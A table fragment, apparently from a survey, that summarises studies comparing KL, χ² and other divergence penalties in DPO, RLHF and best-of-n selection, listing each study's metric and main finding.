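| χPO and DPO on TL;DR (Huang, Zhan and colleagues) | No, same λ | GPT-4o win rate | Similar best results; χPO more robust to weak penalties and long training |
| f-DPO with six penalties on dialogue (Wang and colleagues) | No | Accuracy on preference pairs, diversity | KL most accurate, forward KL most diverse |
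| f-DPO and PPO on film reviews (Wang and colleagues) | Reward plotted against divergence | True reward from a classifier | f-DPO better than PPO under each penalty |
| f-PO with several divergences from one target (Han and colleagues) | Not a test of the penalty | AI-judged benchmarks | Best results with an α-divergence |
| χ² selection and best-of-n (Huang, Block and colleagues) | No, same maximum number of samples | Correct answers | χ² better with weak reward models; similar once n is tuned |
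| χ² and KL penalties in RLHF (Laidlaw and colleagues) | No, best λ for each | Gold reward | 16.94 and 16.81, a difference within the noise |
| χ² and KL penalties in four control tasks (Laidlaw and colleagues) | No, best λ for each | True reward | Mixed; χ² better in 7 of 12 comparisons |
| k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss (Shah and colleagues) | No | Correct answers | Usual KL better than the approximate forward KL |
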